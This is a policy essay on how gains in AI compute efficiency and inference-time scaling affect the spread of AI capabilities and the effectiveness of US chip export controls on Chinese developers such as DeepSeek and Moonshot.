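*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) divides the consequences of efficiency gains into an access effect and a performance effect, an idea taken from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020). The access effect is that more people can afford a given result. Training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, though part of that drop came from cheaper hardware. The performance effect is that everyone gets a better model for the same money.

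Suppose one developer has 200,000 H100s and another has 20,000, and efficiency triples every year for both. After 25 months the smaller developer can train the model that the larger one could train at the start. By then the larger developer can get ten times as much effective compute from its original chips, so it still has a tenfold lead. If it also buys more chips, the lead grows. The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

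The access effect matters more when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a developer with more compute has almost nothing to gain, and everyone else catches up. Sometimes the ceiling is practical, as with a voice assistant that only has to recognise a fixed set of commands.

Encryption was an extreme case of a task where improvement eventually stops helping. Nobody could search every 128-bit key, so a stronger cipher would have added almost no protection. Someone with a free copy of PGP could protect a message about as well as a large company could. Most uses of AI are not like this yet, because a model that makes fewer mistakes or handles longer tasks is worth more.

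The performance effect matters more when a capability appears only above some level of performance, because the developers with the most compute reach it first and have it to themselves for a while. It also matters in direct competition, where being slightly better than the opponent can make a large difference. Pilz and colleagues give trading and law as examples, and the same is probably true of military uses. Leaders can also widen their lead by keeping their methods secret. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019, but in 2023 it disclosed almost nothing about how it built GPT-4.

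Some evidence suggests that both computing power and efficiency gains have large effects. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to training compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold over the period it studied, while algorithmic improvements shared by all developers raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. Below the frontier, the compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by as much as 8,000-fold. Efficiency also differed between developers by as much as 61-fold, so some companies evidently know methods that others don't.

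### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

The best-known evidence that a Chinese company could do without the best chips came from DeepSeek. In December 2024 it released V3, which it said it had trained on 2,048 H800s, a slowed version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. The run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $2 each, for a widely quoted total of $5.6 million. A month later it released R1, which works through a problem before answering. DeepSeek later said that turning V3 into R1 cost an additional $294,000.

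The $5.6 million was an estimate of what renting the chips for the final training run would have cost. It excluded salaries and, as DeepSeek said, earlier research and experiments. Buying the 2,048 chips at $30,000 each would have cost about $61 million. Many people compared the $5.6 million with American companies' entire spending on AI, which made DeepSeek look far more efficient than it was.

The efficiency was real, however. By Epoch AI's estimates, the May 2025 version of R1 took about a fifth as much training compute as the original GPT-4 and scored 142, against 126, on the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The two models came out more than two years apart, and an improvement of that size is in line with the usual estimates of progress.

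DeepSeek was catching up with models that already existed. V3 got 94.1 on the composite score in SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?*, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had come out seven months earlier, got 95.5. SemiAnalysis adds that OpenAI had built GPT-4o mainly to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4, so the frontier had not moved much. R1 came out four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, but *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which compares models on a test of machine learning tasks, found that R1 did not fully catch up.

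V3 is also weak evidence about the current rules, because the H800 has needed a licence since October 2023. DeepSeek's success doesn't show what a company could do with only the chips that the 2023 rule allowed.

### Training on the H20

*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) gives an example of training on chips that the 2023 rule allowed. In November 2024 Tencent published a model called Hunyuan-Large, which it said it had trained on H20s. Gupta and colleagues examined the published code to see how. Tencent had built the model as a "mixture of experts", in which only part of the network processes each word. It used 16-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic, and free Microsoft software to divide the model among many chips. It also turned on a feature that lets chips read one another's memory directly.

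Gupta and colleagues conclude that better software can defeat hardware-based thresholds, and subtitle their paper "The Futility of Hardware-Centric Export Controls". Their example, Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, supports a weaker conclusion. The model did well against other open models, such as Llama 3.1, but they don't compare it with the best closed models of the time. They don't say how many H20s Tencent used, so the extra cost of using weaker chips is unknown. They also describe the H20 as having three-quarters of the H100's performance, but its total processing performance is 15 percent of the H100's.

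American developers can also use every one of these techniques. A method that doubles what an H20 can do will often do much the same for an H100, so Tencent can build better models without narrowing the gap to a company with more and faster chips. The exceptions are techniques that work around a particular weakness of the restricted chips, such as DeepSeek's programming of the H800 to manage its slow links. These narrow the gap, but each can recover only the performance lost to that weakness.

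### Chinese models in 2026

By 2026 several Chinese companies were training strong models on fairly little compute. Moonshot, a start-up in Beijing, released Kimi K2.5 in January. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and gives it a score of 148. OpenAI's GPT-5, released the previous August, scored 150 with an estimated 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Kimi K2.5 therefore came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the compute. Epoch AI labels its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative, and the two-point difference is well within the margin of error.

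Moonshot's next version, Kimi K2.6, scored 152 in April, slightly higher than GPT-5. But three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158. Pilz and colleagues predicted this pattern, in which a smaller developer reaches the old frontier after the leader has moved past it.

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu, two of the main Chinese developers, combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If efficiency improved only threefold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about two years behind. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, by Epoch AI's measure. For that developer to be only seven months behind, efficiency would have to improve about 50-fold a year, which is near the top of Scher's range for catching up. The gap in compute for individual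 training runs may be smaller than the gap in spending, but Chinese developers are clearly achieving more than their share of chips would suggest.

### Learning from other models' outputs

One likely reason is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. A company sends many questions to the stronger model and trains its own on the answers, which would otherwise have taken many experts or a lot of compute to produce. DistilBERT, a small copy of a language model called BERT, was an early example. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute.

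Efficiency estimates usually count the compute that trained the small model but not the compute the large one needed, so some of the apparent progress depends on another company's chips. Epoch AI thinks distillation may help explain how DeepSeek got close to OpenAI's o1 within months, although it also cites an argument that distillation doesn't fully account for how Chinese developers have been catching up.

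Distillation makes it cheaper to reach the level of an existing model, but it doesn't help anyone go beyond that level. A developer that relies on it also needs the leading companies to keep offering their models to the public. American companies can slow their rivals' catching up by limiting how many answers a customer collects or by keeping their best models to themselves. Stopping distillation completely would be very hard, since anyone who can use a model can save its answers.

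### A four-month lag

Epoch AI also tracks the gap between closed models and open-weight ones, whose trained weights anyone can download. In May 2026 it reported that since January the best open models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, which it compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier version of the measure gave three months and 7 points. By either figure, a company that wants a model as good as the best closed one of last spring can often download it.

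The four-month figure probably understates how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on public tests, which developers can train for, with scores on private ones. It found that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make the real lag seven or eight months. The private tests may exaggerate the lag slightly, because testers often use outside companies to host the open models, and some of those companies run them badly. The lag also varies by task. On a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture, open models were about seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

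A lag in months also differs from a gap in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated that the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on another index, had matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time scored 60. The lag is the time since a closed model first reached 51, so it would still be 3.4 months if the best closed model had scored 90.

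Open models' lag also doesn't measure what chip controls have achieved, because not all open models are Chinese, and Chinese developers may have used smuggled or rented chips. Nobody knows how far behind Chinese developers would be if they had been able to buy as many chips as they wanted.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese lab Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Both claims can be true, since a model can do well on general benchmarks and still be worse at breaking into computers. Amodei also has an interest in the question, because his company competes with Chinese labs and he supports the controls.

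### What spreads as encryption did

Knowledge of how to train models efficiently is one part of AI that spreads much as encryption did, and chip licences do nothing to contain it. The leading companies now publish much less than they used to, so Pilz and colleagues expect new methods to spread mainly through leaks, job changes and independent discovery. Publishing less slows the spread but won't stop it, and DeepSeek and other Chinese companies publish a lot.

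*Whack-a-Chip* gives a small example of how quickly software can undo a restriction. Nvidia disables direct communication between its consumer graphics cards, which makes them worse for training. The restriction is only in the driver, the program that operates the card. In 2024 the start-up Tiny Corp published a modified driver that gets around it, which anyone could install.

The other part is the finished model. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can't take them back or check who uses them, although users still need chips to run the model. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds that anyone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards, often with very little compute.

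Gupta and colleagues doubt that the government could control AI software, because courts might treat it as protected speech. They rely on the Bernstein case about encryption source code, which set no binding precedent. A court might also decide that a file of a trillion numbers nobody can read is very different from source code, which programmers read. Whatever the courts decided, an American rule wouldn't bind Moonshot or DeepSeek.

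### A lead or a barrier

Chip controls can have two aims, which efficiency affects differently. One is to keep American developers ahead of Chinese ones at the frontier. Efficiency gains don't defeat this aim by themselves, because the leaders benefit too. The controls can help as long as more compute produces better models and the leaders have much more of it. They would stop helping if AI capabilities reached a limit, or if Chinese companies found important methods that the Americans couldn't copy. The lead they protect may also be fairly short, if a developer with a tenth of the compute falls only seven to twelve months behind.

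The other aim is to keep a particular dangerous capability, such as helping someone design a biological weapon, away from hostile governments or terrorists. Efficiency gains weaken the controls here, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. Suppose a developer needs 200,000 H100s to train the first model with this capability. If efficiency triples each year, then about five years later someone with 750 H100s could train an equivalent model in the same amount of time. With a sixfold improvement each year it would take about three years, and with a sixteenfold improvement about two.

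*The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, describes how efficiency gains would force them to keep lowering the compute threshold for oversight. More developers could also train dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor. If a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train one, controls on compute would probably become unworkable. Some dangerous tools may never have needed much compute. The protein-structure program AlphaFold took about 10<sup>20</sup> operations to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took, and Pilz and colleagues worry that similar tools could help people develop biological weapons.

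Releasing a capable model's weights can shorten these delays much further, because a terrorist group then doesn't need to train anything. The delay becomes the time it takes for an open model to reach the dangerous level, which on recent evidence could be less than a year after the first closed model does. Chip controls affect this only indirectly, by making it slower or more expensive for Chinese companies to train the models they publish.

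Controls can therefore delay the spread of a fixed capability but can't prevent it, and the value of the delay depends on what governments do with it. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers should test their models for dangerous abilities and share the results early, so that others can prepare. In computer security, the leaders' better models could find and fix vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. This may not work in biology, because even a very good model might not find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat worse one designed. Governments would then have to control other things an attacker needs, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

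## What changes when models use more computing power to answer?

Someone who copies a model needs chips to run it, so chip controls can still have some effect after a model leaks. The size of that effect depends on how much computing each answer takes. Until 2024 an answer took very little, but developers have since built models that answer better by using far more computing per question, which is called inference-time scaling. This can weaken chip controls, because some chips that are poor for training are good at answering questions. It can also strengthen them, because a copied model is less useful to someone without enough computing power to run it for long.

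### Thinking longer and trying more often

A trained model can use extra computing power in two main ways. It can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, trying an approach, checking it and starting again. It can also make many separate attempts, from which the model or another program picks the best. If a model has a 5 percent chance of solving a programming problem on each try, the chance that at least one of 100 independent tries works is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or over 99 percent. But the user needs a test to tell which programs work. Toby Ord of Oxford University expects extra computing power during use to help most with tasks whose answers can be checked, as in mathematics and programming, and with tasks that take people a long time (*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, 2025).

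In September 2024, OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, and published a graph of the model's score on a hard mathematics competition against the computing power it used to answer. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), the score rose from about 20 percent to about 80 percent as computing power increased roughly 100-fold. If each tenfold increase raised the score by the same amount, it added about 30 points, and the second 30 points took ten times as much additional computing power as the first. OpenAI left the numbers off the computing axis, so outsiders don't know the actual amounts.

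OpenAI's second curve showed how the score rose with more reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards the model for correct answers. A 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33 to about 66 percent. Ord calculated from the slopes of the two curves that matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI doubts that figure because it rests on a few data points and training methods have probably improved since.

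Ord also cites studies suggesting that ten times more inference compute is often worth three to ten times more pre-training compute. His rule of thumb is about five times. Many methods reach a point where more inference compute doesn't help, but developers have been pushing that point back. OpenAI showed its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model.

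Computing per task has grown partly because models now do bigger jobs, not only because they use more computing on the same question, as Redwood Research points out in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. In another post, Redwood Research estimates that the longest tasks leading models can complete with a 50 percent success rate cost roughly 3 percent of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen. A company with enough chips therefore has good reason to run models on such tasks.

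### Which chips are good at answering

A chip answers a question in two stages. It first reads the question, processing all the words together, which is mostly arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. For every token, it has to fetch the model's weights from memory again, along with the intermediate results it has stored from the conversation. In Epoch AI's detailed model of this process, *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), arithmetic speed limits the reading and memory speed limits the writing.

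The US threshold for AI chips counts only arithmetic, so the H20 was better at inference than its rating implied. Architects' Tech Alliance's *Analysis of Nvidia’s China‑Specific Cut‑Down GPUs* reports that Nvidia cut 41 percent of the cores but kept 96 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second. Nvidia lists the H100 at 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes a second. The H20 therefore reads from memory about 19 percent faster than the H100, though it does arithmetic at 15 percent of the H100's speed. Before sales began, SemiAnalysis reported that one of Nvidia's new chips for China, evidently the H20, would be over 20 percent faster than the H100 at running language models.

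How much the H20's faster writing helps depends on the job. Suppose an H100 needs a tenth of a second to read a question and four seconds to write the answer. The H20 would need about 0.7 and 3.35 seconds, so the two chips would be about equal. If the question came with a long document that took the H100 a second to read, the H20 would need about 10 seconds for the whole job, compared with 5 for the H100. An AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, sends mostly the same text at every step. The chip can store the results of reading that text instead of reading it again, so the H20 does better at such work than its arithmetic speed suggests.

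*The H20 Problem*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, argued that the US government wrote its export controls when inference mattered little to the development of leading models. Developers now use inference to generate training data and to have models practise solving problems during reinforcement learning, so a good inference chip helps with training too. The government has since limited memory as well as arithmetic. The restriction on high-bandwidth memory probably limits inference more than the arithmetic threshold does, since Huawei has had to save its scarce supply for the 950DT, its chip for generating answers.

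Older Nvidia chips also lag newer ones by more at inference than at arithmetic. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an Epoch AI index that accounts for memory and the links between chips. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that on this index a GB300, one of Nvidia's recent chips, matches eight H200s for running agents, although its rated arithmetic speed is less than four times as high. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 would therefore do the work of about 75,000 GB300s. The index measures potential performance, and when Epoch AI checked it with a real model, the GB300 achieved only about half of the predicted output. Even if the H200 fully met its prediction, the GB300 would still match about four of them.

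### Splitting the work

Inference is also easier than training to spread across sites. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argued that this makes China's computing power, which is spread over many small sites, more useful than before. Even 200 smuggled H100s could fill 25 separate eight-chip servers, each running its own copy of a trillion-weight model. Each server has 640 gigabytes of memory, and the model takes up 500 gigabytes if each weight is compressed to half a byte.

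Someone who scatters chips across isolated servers gets fewer answers per chip than a large data center does. A model of that size still has to run on several closely linked chips, and part of the GB300's advantage comes from linking 72 of them in one rack.

Ord points out that if more computing goes into answering, governments will learn less by watching the largest data centers. Rules based on training compute would also miss some capable models. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used 10<sup>26</sup>. By Ord's rule of thumb, a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> if it used 10,000 times more inference compute. A regulator can't easily add inference to the total, because the same model would then be above or below the threshold depending on how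 someone used it.

Using more computing power to answer is a bigger problem for laws about models than for chip controls. Chip controls are based on the number and speed of chips, so they limit inference as well as training.

### How many copies can run at once

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 is an open-weight reasoning model with a trillion weights. How many conversations someone can run with it depends on their chips. One copy of the model can serve many people, because the chips can fetch a piece of it from memory once and use it for every conversation in progress. A cluster can therefore run many more conversations at once than it has room for copies of the model.

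Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6 can generate about 400,000 tokens a second if each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. It assumes that users will accept no less than 35 tokens a second, which means a rack could serve about 11,400 conversations at once. Agents that keep 128,000 tokens in context each use about 40 times as much of the rack's capacity, so it could run only about 290 at once.

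The small cluster in the table has four racks, the most a data center could rent to Chinese companies without exceeding the threshold in the November 2026 rule. The large one has 2,800 racks, with about as many chips as xAI's Colossus had in 2025.

| | 4 racks (288 chips) | 2,800 racks (201,600 chips) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations at once | 46,000 | 32 million |
| Agents with 128,000 tokens in view at once | 1,100 | 800,000 |
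| Answers of 1,000 tokens a day | 138 million | 97 billion |
| Answers of 100,000 tokens a day, at the same writing speed | 1.4 million | 970 million |

The small cluster could give a fairly large country one short answer per person per day. That is more than you would expect from Sastry and colleagues' 2024 warning about needing thousands of chips. Epoch AI's figure may be optimistic, though, because the tests behind it used fewer chips than a full rack. If each answer involves 100 times as much reasoning, the same cluster can serve only a city. Ord similarly calculates that if a newly trained model's abilities depend on 100 times more inference, the developer can use it on only 1 percent as many tasks on the first day.

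The number of agents that a given supply of chips can run also depends on the model. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips produced from 2025 to 2027 could run about 1.9 billion agents based on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open model. The figure for the most capable models is 33 to 171 million, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. An operator short of chips can therefore run at least 11 times as many copies by accepting a weaker model, but so can an operator with plenty of chips.

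### Chinese companies that can't serve their users

Moonshot's experience shows that a company can have a model without being able to offer it widely. It released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and soon stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had surged and it lacked computing power, according to Shen's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (2026). DeepSeek also restricted its service in November, limiting use of its app and website, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek users report chat limits as the service cites capacity constraints* (2026). Users could no longer continue long conversations that had been inactive for more than seven days, and the company reduced how much text they could enter at once, according to HK01's *黃仁勳辭職風波加劇不確定性 中國AI大模型迎至暗時刻？*. The complaints began a few days before the US rule on rented chips took effect, so the rule's enforcement can't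 have caused the shortage.

Chip controls are a likely cause of these shortages but not the only possible one. American companies have had shortages too, and Anthropic has cut its customers' quotas at busy times. Epoch AI estimates that global inference capacity is growing about 3.4-fold a year while demand is growing about tenfold, although its measures of demand are rough.

Chinese companies also earn little from their users. Six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had 419 million monthly users but took in less than a million yuan a day in the first half of 2026, according to a Chinese report cited by HK01. That is under a tenth of a yuan per user per month, which pays for very little reasoning. A free service with that many users might have run short of computing power even without export controls.

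Some evidence suggests that chips are the tighter limit for DeepSeek. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in July that a batch of Nvidia servers pays for itself in about 10 months, and that the company would spend the money it raised on as many as it could get at a reasonable price. Companies usually make an investment that good unless they can't get the servers or the money to buy them. Liang was trying to raise money, so he had a reason to make the return sound high.

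Controls matter much less to companies that only build products on top of existing models. In The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, the founder of a Chinese education company says the effect on such businesses has been minimal, because few train their own models and those that do don't need very advanced chips.

### How long the high cost lasts

Ord argues that inference-time scaling makes stolen and open-weight models less valuable, because whoever runs them has to pay for the inference. A thief who used a model as widely as its developer does would spend far more on running it than they had saved on training. His argument assumed that training would stay at about the scale of GPT-4, as reports at the time suggested. The largest training runs have since grown to probably more than five times that scale, so stealing a model saves the thief more than Ord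 expected.

Epoch AI questions how long inference will stay expensive. It estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year, as smaller models become able to do what larger ones did, models reason more concisely, and chips get cheaper. OpenAI's o4-mini took about 43 million tokens to reach about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score in December. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost was about a third as much.

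At those rates, a model that needs 100 times more inference than its owner can afford becomes affordable in two to three years. The pace may slow, since there is probably a minimum size below which a model can't be generally capable, and small models trained on larger ones' answers tend to be less reliable than their test scores suggest. A chip shortage therefore only delays wide use of any particular ability, though new abilities may still be expensive at first.

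Developers can also use more computing power in training so that a model needs less to answer. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind trained to play the board game Go. The program searched through thousands of possible continuations to choose each move, and its developers trained its network to predict what the search would choose. They then repeated the process with the improved network. By the end, the network had a rating of 3,055 without any search, about the level of a human professional. With search, it reached 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s.

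If the same process works for language models, which Ord says is not at all clear, developers will need many chips for training, but the finished file will contain more of the model's ability. Chip controls would then slow developers more but do less to limit anyone who got a copy.

### One answer or millions

Anyone who had an encryption program could use it to encrypt one message or millions. A model's owner is in nearly the same position if they need only a few answers. Ord estimates that a model of GPT-4's size takes about 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train and about 10<sup>15</sup> to write an ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens. Even an answer that used 100,000 times more computing would take only a hundred-thousandth as much as the training. An intelligence agency with one difficult question, or a terrorist group that wants a single set of instructions, could use one server and wait for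 the answer. At 35 tokens a second, 100,000 tokens of reasoning take about 48 minutes. Chip controls can do little to prevent this kind of use once the weights are public.

The situation is similar for millions of short answers, such as translations or summaries of messages. The 288 chips in the small cluster could write 138 million of them a day. Many companies and nearly all governments could get that many chips, legally or not.

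Unlike encryption software, a model that reasons at length needs a lot of hardware to run at a large scale. A government could download Kimi K2.6 in a few hours, but to run a million agents day and night, each with 128,000 tokens of text in view, it would need about 3,500 racks, or 250,000 recent Nvidia chips. Epoch AI gives the hypothetical example of an AI that can copy a complicated piece of software for $50,000 when the ability first appears. Almost any government could pay for that once, but doing it a million times would cost $50 billion.
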